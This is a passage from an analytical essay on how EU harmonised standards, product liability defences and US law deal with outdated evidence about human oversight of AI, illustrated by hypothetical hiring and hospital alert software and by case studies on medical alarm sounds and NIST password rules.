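More often, an edition loses its legal effect because the Commission cites a newer one. The Commission usually sets a later date for withdrawing the old reference, which gives companies time to redesign and retest their products. Until that date, providers can follow either edition, although the old one is based on older evidence.

If the Commission cited the corrected oversight standard in mid-2035 and allowed a year for the change, a company could claim the presumption for the failed screen until mid-2036, more than six years after the studies appeared. If CEN and CENELEC kept their promise to start the next version at once and finished it in three years, the company could claim it only until mid-2031, a year and a half after the studies. But the committee could take the studies into account only if it was still accepting comments in December 2029,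 which would be very late for an edition due in mid-2030.

The end of the transition period normally affects tools that a company puts on the market afterwards. Employers that bought the tool earlier do not have to replace it just because the Commission has withdrawn the old reference, so they may keep using the failed screen for much longer unless the company corrects it under Article 20 or an authority intervenes.

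### When an authority acts against one product

A national market surveillance authority can act before a new edition of the standard is published. If it has sufficient reason to think that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act (Article 79, ai-act-law.eu). If it finds that the system does not comply, it must order corrective action to be taken within 15 working days at most.

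If the company does not take adequate action, the authority can restrict the tool or take it off its national market, and must notify the Commission and the other member states. If the Commission or another member state's authority contests the measure, the Commission has six months from the notification to decide whether it was justified. If it was, and the fault came from the standard, Article 81 requires the Commission to use the formal objection procedure. Action against a single ranking tool could therefore lead to the clause being withdrawn for everyone. In the meantime, other companies that followed the clause keep their presumption of conformity, even though their screens may have the same fault.

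An authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act. Under *Article 82*, it must first evaluate the system and consult the relevant public body for fundamental rights. If the authority finds that the system complies but still presents a risk, it must require the company to remove the risk without undue delay. The company must correct every affected system it has made available in the EU. The European Commission then decides whether the national measure is justified.

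The company could have to change its screen under Article 82 even if it won the argument about the presumption. The article covers risks to fundamental rights, so an authority could use it if recruiters were approving rankings that discriminated against women. It would be harder to use if the screen only let through some mediocre shortlists.

### How the courts made standards part of EU law

Until 2016, many lawyers thought it obvious that standards were not part of EU law, because they are voluntary and private bodies write them (van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin, 2017, *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*). That changed with a dispute over crushed stone that James Elliott Construction had bought from Irish Asphalt for a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked.

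The case depended partly on EN 13242:2002, a harmonised standard for such materials, which the Irish contract applied through a national version. In December 2014 the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the EU court had the power to interpret the standard. The Court of Justice ruled 22 months later, in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (27 October 2016), that it did, because the standard formed part of EU law. It stressed that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work on a harmonised standard, and that the standard has legal effect only once the Commission has published its reference.

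According to EU Law Radar, the Court held that national law alone decides whether such a standard supplies an implied term of a private supply contract, so the contractor's claim remained a matter for Irish law. If an employer sued the ranking company because the tool did not do what the contract promised, the presumption would not settle the case, although a court might treat the standard as useful evidence.

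Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thinks it opens the way for EU courts to become more involved in technical standardisation. *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* interprets it much more narrowly, as a statement about which questions national courts may refer to the Court of Justice.

Later cases favour the broader reading. In January 2017 the General Court decided *Global Garden Products* (T-474/15), a dispute over a lawnmower and superseded editions of a standard. The Commission has since accepted, on the basis of that judgment, that companies can go to court to challenge its decisions on citing standards, so it has to be able to defend each citation there.

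The next case concerned public access to harmonised standards. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and the General Court upheld its refusal in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice reversed that judgment in case C-588/21 P. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing these four, since people need to be able to read a standard to find out whether a product meets the law.

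Researchers can more easily notice that a standard is out of date if they can read it. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers often define robustness differently from the standards because copyright restricts access to them. The same could happen with automation bias. A psychologist who can't read the clause on testing for it may run a good experiment on a slightly different question, and the standards committee then has to guess whether her result applies.

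### Stricter checks and slower citation

If a harmonised standard is part of EU law, the Commission is accountable for its content. In July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control and accountability in standardisation. Since late 2018 the Commission has cited standards through formal implementing decisions instead of simple notices. EUROGIP's *Legal opinion on the European standardisation system*, which summarises an expert opinion for the German economics ministry, describes a significant change in how the Commission requests and handles harmonised standards after *James Elliott*.

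CEN and CENELEC blame these legal checks for much of the delay in drafting. DIGITALEUROPE's *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024) also calls for better citation, and proposes reassessing the risk attached to the presumption of conformity. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which benefit from faster citation and would probably accept a few more weak clauses in return.

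The available figures neither confirm nor refute this criticism. Citation is years faster than before the 2012 regulation, but that comparison covers more than a decade and several reforms. It also leaves out checks during drafting, and citation might have become even faster without the court rulings.

Stricter checks also do little to keep the evidence current, and any delay they cause makes it older. The Commission compares the text with the law and its own request, so a clause can match Article 14 even if it depends on an experiment that later studies have contradicted. An official who knew the research could object, but the regulation does not require anyone to look for it.

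### Why references carry dates

Standards often refer to other standards for definitions or test methods. A dated reference gives the year and means only that edition, while an undated reference means the latest edition. Suppose the clause on automation bias required providers to use a test from a separate document. If the reference were dated 2026, they would have to use that year's version, but if it were undated, they would move to a better test as soon as its committee published it.

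An undated reference could help the harmonised standard keep up with research, but it would also make the new test part of the standard, and so of EU law, without the Commission having read it. The committee responsible for the test might have improved it or made it easier to pass. Since the Commission has to answer in court for what it cites, it prefers dated references, which point to a text it can examine.

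This also gives companies some certainty. A provider can find out exactly which test applies and does not have to repeat its work just because another committee has published a new edition.

The drawback is that a single outdated document can keep several standards out of date. If the test committee corrects its method in 2030, the oversight standard continues to require the 2026 version until its own committee changes the reference. Even that small amendment normally requires an enquiry, and the Commission then has to cite the amended standard. If the test takes its definitions from a third document, a correction to those definitions reaches the ranking company only after both the test and the oversight standard have been revised.

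The need for dated references is also an obstacle to Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias. That would be an undated reference to an entire literature, with no committee to decide which papers count. A clause requiring each provider to review the research every year and record what it changed as a result would be easier for the Commission to accept. The wording would stay fixed while the research changed, but an authority would have to judge whether the provider had read the right studies and drawn reasonable conclusions.

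## The state-of-the-art defence in product liability

The presumption of conformity protects a manufacturer against regulators. But an injured person usually sues under product liability law, which applies a stricter test of what the manufacturer could have known. A manufacturer can therefore follow every clause of a cited standard and still have to pay compensation.

Hospital software illustrates this area of law better than the ranking tool, which can keep applicants from getting a job but seldom injures them. Suppose a program monitors patients' heart rate, breathing and blood tests, and alerts a nurse when it predicts a dangerous decline. If nurses get used to ignoring the alerts, a patient may suffer brain damage that a quick response would have prevented.

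### Strict liability and the exception for unknown risks

European product liability law goes back to the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 25 July 1985* (1985). Discussions of it began around 1970 in light of the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug taken during pregnancy caused severe birth defects. The directive makes producers liable for damage from defective products even if they took every care. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

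Under the development risk defence in Article 7(e), a producer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it put the product into circulation. The directive allowed countries to leave this defence out if they thought it weakened consumer protection too much, and Finland and Luxembourg did so.

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 worded the defence more loosely, so that it depended on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission took the UK to court, arguing that this wording turned strict liability into ordinary negligence, since a producer could avoid liability by showing that it had taken its industry's usual precautions.

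In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997) (C-300/95), the European Court of Justice ruled for the United Kingdom, partly because the Commission could not point to any British judgment that had misapplied the directive. The court also explained how the defence works. The test is the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced level, and not specifically "the practices and safety standards in use in the industrial sector". The law presumes that the producer was informed, whatever it actually knew, but the knowledge must have been accessible at the time.

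The standard for this defence is close to the strictest of the three levels in the Kalkar decision. The AI Act refers only to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a research finding can count in a liability case years before it counts under Article 14.

Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, illustrated what "accessible" means with an example. A manufacturer in Europe can be expected to know of an American study in an international English-language journal, but not of the same research by an academic in Manchuria, published in Chinese in a journal that never leaves the region. Mr Justice Burton discussed this example in the English case *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* reproduces. He thought unpublished research kept inside a company's own laboratory was a better example. Machine translation has probably made language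 a weak excuse since 1997, but research that companies keep secret is still just as hard to obtain.

Tesauro also thought that once one scientist has warned that a product may be hazardous, the manufacturer no longer faces an unforeseeable risk, even if every other expert disagrees. The Court did not expressly adopt this part of his advice, but both sides in the English case accepted it as the law.

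### Why following a standard does not meet the test

The committee writing the oversight standard probably stopped incorporating new research around the end of the enquiry in autumn 2026. Software that goes on sale in November 2027 could fully comply with the standard without reflecting a year of newer studies or any older minority finding that the committee set aside. Under C-300/95, one accessible study from either group would defeat the defence if it revealed the defect.

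The standard may still matter when the court decides whether the product is defective. According to Burton's summary on legalguide.ie, the legal scholar Simon Whittaker suggested in a 1985 article that compliance with safety standards might be admissible but not conclusive evidence on that question, and that it would not give the producer the defence in Article 7(e).

In 1999, a court in Amsterdam gave compliance with guidance even less weight. A patient had received HIV-infected blood from a donor who had caught the virus too recently for the screening test to detect it. The blood foundation replied that it had followed the relevant guidance. The court held that this had no bearing on what the public could expect, which was blood free of HIV. The foundation still won because the court accepted the development risk defence.

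The English court reached the opposite result two years later. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood or blood products received from March 1988 onwards. About one bag in a hundred carried the virus. Doctors knew of the risk but rarely told patients, and screening did not start until September 1991. The blood authorities argued that the defence should cover them if they could not detect the infection in a particular bag. The judge, Burton, held that a known risk falls outside the defence, even if nobody can find the defect in the individual product.

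The disagreement matters for human oversight because researchers have known for decades that overseers rely too much on automation and stop noticing its failures, but nobody can predict which nurse will dismiss which alert. On Burton's reasoning, the manufacturer could not defend itself by arguing that one nurse's behaviour was unpredictable, because the general risk was known before it sold the first copy. The Amsterdam court's reasoning might help the manufacturer more. Neither judgment binds courts in other countries.

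### The new rules from 9 December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. Its original wording covered products launched after 9 December and left those launched before 9 December under the old directive, so neither would have covered a product launched on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed the gap. Older products stay under the old rules, and courts will probably apply both directives well into the 2030s.

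The new directive expressly treats software as a product. According to its recitals (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024), this includes AI systems and software used over the internet, and a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt only if the developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

The new directive also changes the date at which courts assess knowledge. Under the old one, courts considered only knowledge from before the producer put the product into circulation. The new defence, in Article 11(1)(e), also covers the time the product was within the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates. A hospital program that receives monthly updates may stay under its manufacturer's control for its whole life, so research published years after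 the sale can count.

The wording leaves some room for argument. The manufacturer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on the market "or" during the period of control. A defence lawyer could argue that proving the first is enough. But the recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading, and the lenient reading would make the words about control almost pointless. No court has had to decide this yet.

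Manufacturers have a further defence for defects that probably arose after the sale. Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software within their control, or from the lack of an update "necessary to maintain safety". According to the recitals, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. A manufacturer that decides against one may still have to compensate people who are injured as a result. The recitals mostly discuss security vulnerabilities, so a manufacturer might argue that a redesigned alert is not the kind of update the lawmakers had in mind, but the article itself is not limited to security updates. An improvement does not by itself create liability for the previous version, because Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective only because a better one exists.

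Other provisions make it harder to blame the overseer. Foreseeable use includes what people do when they lose concentration, and a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. For products whose whole purpose is to prevent damage, such as smoke alarms, courts must consider any failure to prevent it. A mistake by a third party, such as the nurse, does not reduce the manufacturer's liability towards the patient. A sentence in the manual telling nurses to respond to every alert would therefore do little to protect the manufacturer from liability.

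The directive also makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims. The court presumes that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. Article 14 of the AI Act might count as such a requirement. A manufacturer that had followed a cited standard would answer that the Act presumes its product conforms, and the claimant would probably have to rebut that presumption before she could rely on the presumption of defect. The directive contains no presumption that a product is free of defects if it follows a standard.

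Once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, she can ask the court to make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technical complexity of the case makes proof excessively difficult, she may only need to show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely.

Member states can still restrict the development risk defence. Those that already exclude it may keep their rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. New exclusions must apply to specific categories of products, serve the public interest and be proportionate. The member state must also normally wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. A member state could try to justify an exclusion for AI systems whose safety depends on a human overseer, but it would have to explain why these systems need stricter rules than other new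 technology.

### Defects that follow from mandatory rules

A manufacturer has a separate defence if complying with the law made the defect unavoidable. The 1985 directive limited this defence to compliance with "mandatory regulations issued by the public authorities". Article 11(1)(d) of the new directive refers simply to "legal requirements", and according to its recitals, compliance must have been precisely the reason for the defect.

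Suppose a regulation required every hospital alert to use one particular tone, and nurses confused it with the tone of the infusion pumps. The manufacturer would have a good case that the law caused the confusion, because it could not have sold the program with a different sound. If the regulation only set a minimum volume, the manufacturer could have chosen a more distinctive sound, and would find it much harder to blame the law.

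A harmonised standard normally leaves the manufacturer even more freedom, because following it is voluntary. A manufacturer that follows it to keep the presumption of conformity is responding to commercial pressure, not a legal requirement.

The manufacturer's best reply would rely on *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The new phrase "legal requirements" is also broader than the old one. But the Court based its ruling on the legal effects of standards and did not make them compulsory, so the argument would probably fail. It would be stronger if a regulation or a licence condition made a particular standard mandatory for the product.

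### An injury in 2030

Suppose the Commission cites the oversight standard in mid-2027, and the hospital software goes on sale that November. Its alerts follow the standard exactly. In March 2029, a study published in an English-language journal shows that nurses ignore most alerts of this design. In May 2030, a nurse dismisses an alert, and the patient suffers brain damage. The patient sues the manufacturer.

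The 2024 directive applies because the software went on sale after 8 December 2026, and it covers brain damage as a personal injury. The patient still has to prove that the alerts made the product defective. He could argue that people are entitled to expect a warning system to get a nurse's attention. The manufacturer would point to the standard and perhaps to hospitals where the system worked well.

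The patient could not easily use a breach of Article 14 to get a presumption of defect, because the software went on sale before August 2028 and probably falls under the AI Act's exemption for older systems. He might find a breach of medical device law instead.

If the court finds a defect, the result depends on whether the manufacturer could update the software. In the first case, the manufacturer sold the program on a sealed device and kept no means of changing it. Its control ended in November 2027, so the study from 2029 is too late to count. The manufacturer can use the defence if no accessible research from before the sale revealed the problem.

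That might be difficult, and much depends on how the court describes the defect. The manufacturer would describe it narrowly, as a flaw in this particular combination of sounds and colours, which nobody had tested by 2027, while the patient would describe it as an alert that busy staff learn to ignore, a risk known long before then. If the court follows Burton and accepts the patient's description, the manufacturer loses even without the study.

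If the manufacturer sends out updates over the internet, it keeps control of the product until the injury, by which time the study has been available for fourteen months. On the stricter reading of Article 11(1)(e), the defence then fails, even if the committee has not yet revised the standard and the manufacturer has never heard of the study.

A single study is enough to defeat the defence if courts follow Tesauro, but it may not be enough to prove the defect. The patient has to convince the court that nurses ignore such alerts, and one small experiment could be wrong. For example, a later trial did not confirm the result of the Polish colonoscopy study. The patient has a much stronger case if several research groups have found the same thing.

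Replications can also help the claimant if they appear after the injury. The defence concerns what people could have discovered while the manufacturer had control of the product, but the court can use the best evidence available at trial to decide whether the alerts actually failed, which is a question of fact. A study from 2029 could therefore defeat the defence, and replications from 2031 could prove that the study was right.

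| | One study by May 2030 | Several studies that agree by May 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| No updates after the sale | The defence succeeds if earlier research did not reveal the defect; the patient also has weak proof of a defect | The same rule applies to the defence; the patient has better proof of a defect |
| Updates over the internet | The defence probably fails, but the patient may not manage to prove the defect | The defence probably fails, and the patient has strong proof of a defect |

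Small changes in the facts could alter these results. If the study had appeared two days before the injury, the manufacturer could argue that the information had no realistic chance to circulate. The directive does not mention any grace period for designing a fix. If the manufacturer had sent a corrected alert and the hospital had not installed it, the recitals suggest that the manufacturer should not be liable for the missing update. If Finland and Luxembourg keep their exclusions, a manufacturer could not use the defence there at all.

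The sealed-device case would be more complicated if a hospital had bought its copy in late 2029. The manufacturer would have put that copy on the market after the study appeared, so the model's earlier launch date would probably not help the manufacturer's defence.

### Negligence and United States law

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the manufacturer did not take reasonable care. One isolated study might not change what a reasonable manufacturer would do, particularly if the experts it consulted had good reasons to doubt the result. Strict liability is harsher in principle, but legal scholars disagree about how much difference it makes. Jane Stapleton argued in 1994 that the European directive seldom imposes more on manufacturers than negligence law does, according to legalguide.ie. Burton thought his judgment in the blood case had answered her pessimism.

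American courts have long treated industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a storm sank the barges. The crews would have heard a weather warning in time to shelter if they had had radio receivers, but few tug owners supplied them. A federal appeals court still held the tugs' owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

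Courts would probably treat a voluntary standard for AI oversight similarly. The manufacturer could show the jury that it followed the standard, and the patient could show that safer alerts were available and affordable. Radio receivers were a relatively easy case, because the device existed and obviously worked. A manufacturer is harder to blame for not adopting a remedy whose benefit researchers still dispute.

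Even compliance with a government safety regulation is usually only evidence in an American product liability case, and a jury can still find the product defective. Some states give compliance more weight. Texas law, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if it complied with a mandatory federal safety standard that governs the risk. The presumption does not cover voluntary standards. The injured person can rebut it by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, which comes close to a direct test of whether the standard has kept up with the evidence.

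Several state lawmakers have also tried to reward companies that follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. The best-known example was Colorado's 2024 AI law. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), companies using AI for important decisions could show reasonable care by keeping a risk management programme consistent with the AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

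Colorado has since abandoned this approach. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the affirmative defences. Under the new law, companies therefore have no duty of care that they could show they met by following the NIST framework.

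The replacement keeps a role for human judgement by letting people request "meaningful human review" after an automated system contributes to an adverse decision, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, who until 2030 must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. A company in Colorado that learns late about a problem with its human reviewers may therefore get two months to fix it, whereas the European liability rules contain no such period.

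Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, still gives companies some credit for following a framework. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised framework. The phrase "most recent version" works like an undated reference in a European standard, so the company has to keep up with NIST's revisions. This defence applies when the attorney general enforces the AI law, and would not protect the hospital software's manufacturer against a claim by the injured patient.

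### Losses that the directive does not cover

The 2024 directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of private data. Its recitals say that discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial loss should not by themselves trigger liability. A woman whom the ranking tool wrongly placed 180th has lost a chance at a salary and perhaps suffered discrimination, but she cannot claim for either under the directive.

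There is a narrow exception because the directive treats medically recognised damage to psychological health as personal injury. An applicant who developed depression could in theory claim compensation for the illness and the resulting losses. She would have to prove that the defective tool caused the illness, which would be difficult if other employers had also rejected her.

Otherwise she has to rely on other laws. She could sue the employer for discrimination, and EU equality law eases her burden of proof once she points to facts that suggest discrimination. A claim against the company that made the tool would usually depend on national negligence law. She would have to show what the company did wrong, how the tool treated her application and whether she would have been hired otherwise.

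In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. The directive would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, a presumption that the defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The applicant may have lost less than it seems. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note that citizens' groups already thought the proposal protected commercial secrets better than it protected claimants, and left claimants with too much to prove. Wilson and colleagues add that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe a product as having a "human in the loop" without saying what that person did. The ranking tool might therefore have fallen outside the proposal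 if a recruiter made the final decision, even if she barely looked at the scores.

The hospital software's manufacturer has to consider injured patients as well as regulators. The ranking company has less reason to worry about private claims, although poor oversight of its tool could affect thousands of applicants. For systems like the ranking tool, nearly all the pressure to go beyond an outdated standard has to come from the AI Act's duties and the authorities that enforce them.

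### Whether liability makes manufacturers act sooner

In principle, liability law could partly solve the problem of slow standards. Even if the committee takes until 2035 to correct its clause on alerts, the manufacturer of the hospital software risks paying for injuries from 2029 onwards. It cannot exclude this liability by contract, and one study may be enough to defeat its state-of-the-art defence. A careful manufacturer would therefore follow the research and change the alerts before anyone required it to.

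The pressure is weaker if injured people seldom sue. A patient may never learn that the software raised an alert, or may blame the nurse. Insurance also spreads the cost, so a manufacturer might pay a slightly higher premium for years rather than redesign a product that sells well. The AI Act's exemption for older systems also discourages a major redesign of the alerts.

A manufacturer could also respond by avoiding knowledge of problems. Suppose its engineers propose a trial to measure how often nurses ignore the alerts. If the result is bad, a court could order the company to disclose it, and under the recitals, disclosure can include documents the defendant has to compile for the case. A lawyer might well advise against running the trial. In an American negligence case, even minutes of a standards meeting showing that the company's engineer had discussed the problem could hurt the company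 if it then did nothing.

The European defence reduces this incentive, because the manufacturer must prove that the defect could not have been discovered. A company that refuses to carry out a well-known kind of test cannot easily argue that the problem was undiscoverable. If nurses dismissed nine out of ten alerts within a second, an expert hired by the patient could find that pattern in the company's own logs in an afternoon. The AI Act's monitoring duties also make it harder for manufacturers to avoid learning about defects in the systems it covers.

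The rule is less helpful when a company has done the research itself and must decide whether to publish it. Published results may defeat the defence for every manufacturer with a similar design and give injured patients evidence against the company. If the company keeps the results secret, a standards committee would learn nothing from them, and competitors could probably still use the defence because they had no access to the findings. The company itself would have trouble claiming that research in its own laboratory was inaccessible to it, although the Court of Justice has not dealt with that situation.

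There is little direct evidence about which of these effects is stronger. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Third Report on the Product Liability Directive*, the Commission considered two studies for its 2006 report. One, by the Italian research institute Fondazione Rosselli, examined the development risk defence and supported keeping it, mainly because of its expected benefits for innovation and insurance. That study was completed in 2004, too early to provide evidence about software that changes after the sale.

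American research on medical devices suggests that the effect of liability on innovation varies. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017) that laws limiting the liability of healthcare providers were associated with fewer new device patents, perhaps because doctors and hospitals had less reason to buy safer equipment. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they found the opposite effect for medical implants, where patenting fell after liability risk suddenly rose for suppliers of materials. Patents measure invention but do not show whether a company tested how people used its products or what it did with the results.

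The 2024 directive may itself lead to better information. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database. The Commission must also evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030. There will probably not be many judgments by then about overseers who ignored an AI system, because a patient injured in 2030 would have three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and the liable company.

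## Four cases in which standards met new evidence

The oversight standard has no history yet, so nobody knows how its committee will react when a study contradicts one of its clauses. Other committees and regulators have already faced this. Three of the cases below concern what people do: whether a nurse recognises an alarm, how an office worker chooses a password, and how quickly a pilot corrects a fault. The fourth concerns attackers on wireless networks, where the industry was certifying a replacement within two years.

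### Medical alarm sounds

IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on electrical medical equipment. Its 2006 edition gave manufacturers eight short melodies, one for general use and seven for particular problems, such as low oxygen or a power failure. In their urgent form, all eight had the same rhythm of three notes, a pause and two more, so a nurse could tell them apart only by the tune.

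The drafters assumed that clinicians could learn the melodies, and they built in a few memory aids. The ventilation melody, for instance, rises and falls a little like breathing. But *Updating an International Medical Device Standard* (Edworthy, McNeer and colleagues) notes that researchers tested the melodies only after the standard was published, and that existing research already gave reasons to expect trouble. *Learning medical alarms whilst performing other tasks* (Edworthy, Meredith and colleagues, 2013) summarises one of those tests, in which only one of 22 nurses could identify every alarm after two training sessions. Nurses with musical training did better.

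A better option had existed since 1986, when psychologists designed a set of hospital alarms for an earlier version of the standard. Interested parties could phone in to hear the sounds and give an opinion. The sounds were then dropped without any test of how well people recognised them. In 2015, Atyeo and Sanderson compared the melodies with a set similar to the 1986 sounds and found that nurses did better with the 1986-style set.

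The eventual replacements are auditory icons, everyday sounds that suggest the problem, such as a heartbeat for the heart or a shaken pillbox for drugs. Edworthy, McNeer and colleagues report results for volunteers who learned the sounds and tried to locate them. *Auditory icon alarms are more accurately and quickly identified* (2018) describes a trial with 20 anaesthesia providers in a simulated intensive care unit.

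| Test | Errors with the melodies | Errors with auditory icons |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers identify the alarm | More than 50% after ten exposures | About 20% after one exposure |
| Anaesthesia providers identify the alarm | 57% | 12% |
| Volunteers locate the alarm | About 25% | About 10% |

The anaesthesia providers also responded three seconds faster with the icons. The trial was small, and much of the evidence for the icons comes from the team that designed them. The case against the melodies is stronger, because other researchers made it first. *The recognizability and localizability of auditory alarms*, by Edworthy, Reid and colleagues, notes that even Frank Block, who designed the melodies, called for their replacement in 2008.

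How much the confusion matters on a ward is less certain, since a nurse there can look at the monitor as well as listen. Between 2005 and 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration received 566 reports of deaths linked to alarms on monitoring devices. But hospital alarms cause many other problems, false alarms above all, so the total does not show whether anyone died because a nurse mistook one melody for another.

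The committee amended the standard in 2012, four years after Block's appeal. It kept the melodies and adjusted details such as how gradually each note could begin. Judy Edworthy, a psychologist at the University of Plymouth, then joined the committee's American counterpart, which has an open membership policy. She received two research grants from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which runs the American committee, and presented her first results to the international working group in 2016. The working group chose the icons and asked for more tests.

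By the end of 2018 the new sounds had reached a third committee draft, with comments due by 1 February 2019, according to AAMI's *Alarm Sounds Review* (2018). The IEC issued the amendment in July 2020 (IEC, 2020), about twelve years after the early studies and Block's appeal. Perhaps half of that time was spent designing and testing replacements, work that the first drafters had largely skipped. If the committee had acted immediately in 2008, it would have had no tested sounds to replace the melodies, except possibly those from 1986.

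Hospitals have been slower still to adopt the new sounds. Edworthy, Talbot and Martin (2025), in *Responding to clinical alarms in unfolding simulated clinical scenarios*, describe uptake as apparently slow and say that devices tend to play the old general alarm for every problem, so the nurse has to work out which problem it is. They blame the delay partly on users, who expect an alarm to sound a particular way. The amended IEC (2006) standard also still has an annex for the melodies, next to the one for the new sounds.

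The same paper gives a reason not to expect too much from the change. Its 83 volunteers had to learn only three alarms, and they averaged about 10.7 correct answers with the icons and 9.6 with adapted versions of the old general alarm. That gap was far smaller than in the tests with eight alarms.

### Password rules

In June 2004 NIST, the US standards institute, published its *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, which included advice on passwords for federal agencies. Many companies copied this advice. An appendix estimates, in bits, how hard a password is to guess. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs.

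For a password that users choose themselves, the first character counts for 4 bits and each of the next seven for 2, so eight characters count for 18 bits. Requiring capitals and symbols adds 6 bits, and checking the password against a dictionary of common passwords adds another 6, for a total of 30. Each 6-bit bonus multiplies the attacker's work by 64.

The writers knew that the bonus for capitals and symbols was doubtful. They expected people to meet such a rule in the simplest way, with a capital at the start and a symbol at the end, or a dollar sign in place of an "s". They also warned that if passwords had to look highly random, people would write them down and stick them to their monitors. They had little data on what people chose under particular rules, because system administrators were reluctant to share it. The writers therefore based their estimates on the predictability of ordinary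 English text and called the result a "very rough rule of thumb".

The document probably did not recommend changing passwords every 90 days, although that is the best-known part of this story and *Why Your 'Strong' Password Isn't That Strong* (Reilly, 2017) says it did. The 2006 version of the appendix contains no such advice. In one of its examples, users change their passwords every two years, and in another, every ten.

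In the two-year example, a system locks an account for a day after six wrong guesses. An attacker then gets 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 guesses before the password changes, while the guideline's security target allows about 65,000. At that rate, the user could have kept the password for almost thirty years and still met the target. Administrators who required a new password every three months took that interval from some other tradition, even if they cited NIST.

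Evidence about real users arrived around 2010. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter studied more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose owners had to change their passwords regularly. Many had altered the old password slightly, for example by increasing a number at the end. With a stolen file of scrambled passwords, an attacker who knew the old password could find the new one within seconds for 41% of the accounts. For 17% of the accounts, five guesses at the login page were enough.

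Meanwhile, hackers had leaked passwords from several websites, including one collection of more than 32 million. Researchers ran cracking programs against them and found that NIST's estimates poorly predicted how well the passwords resisted cracking. Where a rule required three digits, many people added "123", which any good cracking program tries early.

NIST revised the guideline in 2011 and 2013 but kept its method of estimating password strength in bits. The British government advised against regular password changes in 2015, and NIST's complete rewrite of June 2017 largely agreed, according to the security blog Bentham's Gaze. NIST now advised organisations not to impose rules on character types or require periodic password changes. Bill Burr, who had written the original advice, told the Wall Street Journal that summer that he regretted much of what he had done.

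*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) turned two of NIST's recommendations on passwords into prohibitions by changing "should not" to "shall not". Organisations that follow the guidelines may no longer require a mixture of character types. They may require a new password only if there is evidence that someone has compromised the old one. They must also check new passwords against a list of common and leaked ones, and require at least 15 characters where the password is the only protection. The revision took almost four years, with two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025).

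Other standards did not follow. The payment card industry's security standard, which binds businesses that accept cards, still required passwords to mix letters and numbers in its 2022 edition. It also still required passwords to be changed every 90 days when they were the only login factor, unless the company continuously analysed the security of its accounts. A business that wants to comply with both documents must add a second login factor or this kind of analysis, and the two still conflict on whether to require a mixture of characters.

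The old rules probably lasted partly because they were easy to audit. An inspector can quickly confirm that a system requires a symbol and a new password every quarter, but measuring how guessable the passwords are takes a cracking program and access to the data. Other organizations also dropped the caution in NIST's appendix when they copied the advice, turning a rough estimate into a fixed requirement in their own policies. NIST could not correct those policies by revising its own text.

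### Pilot response in the Boeing 737 MAX

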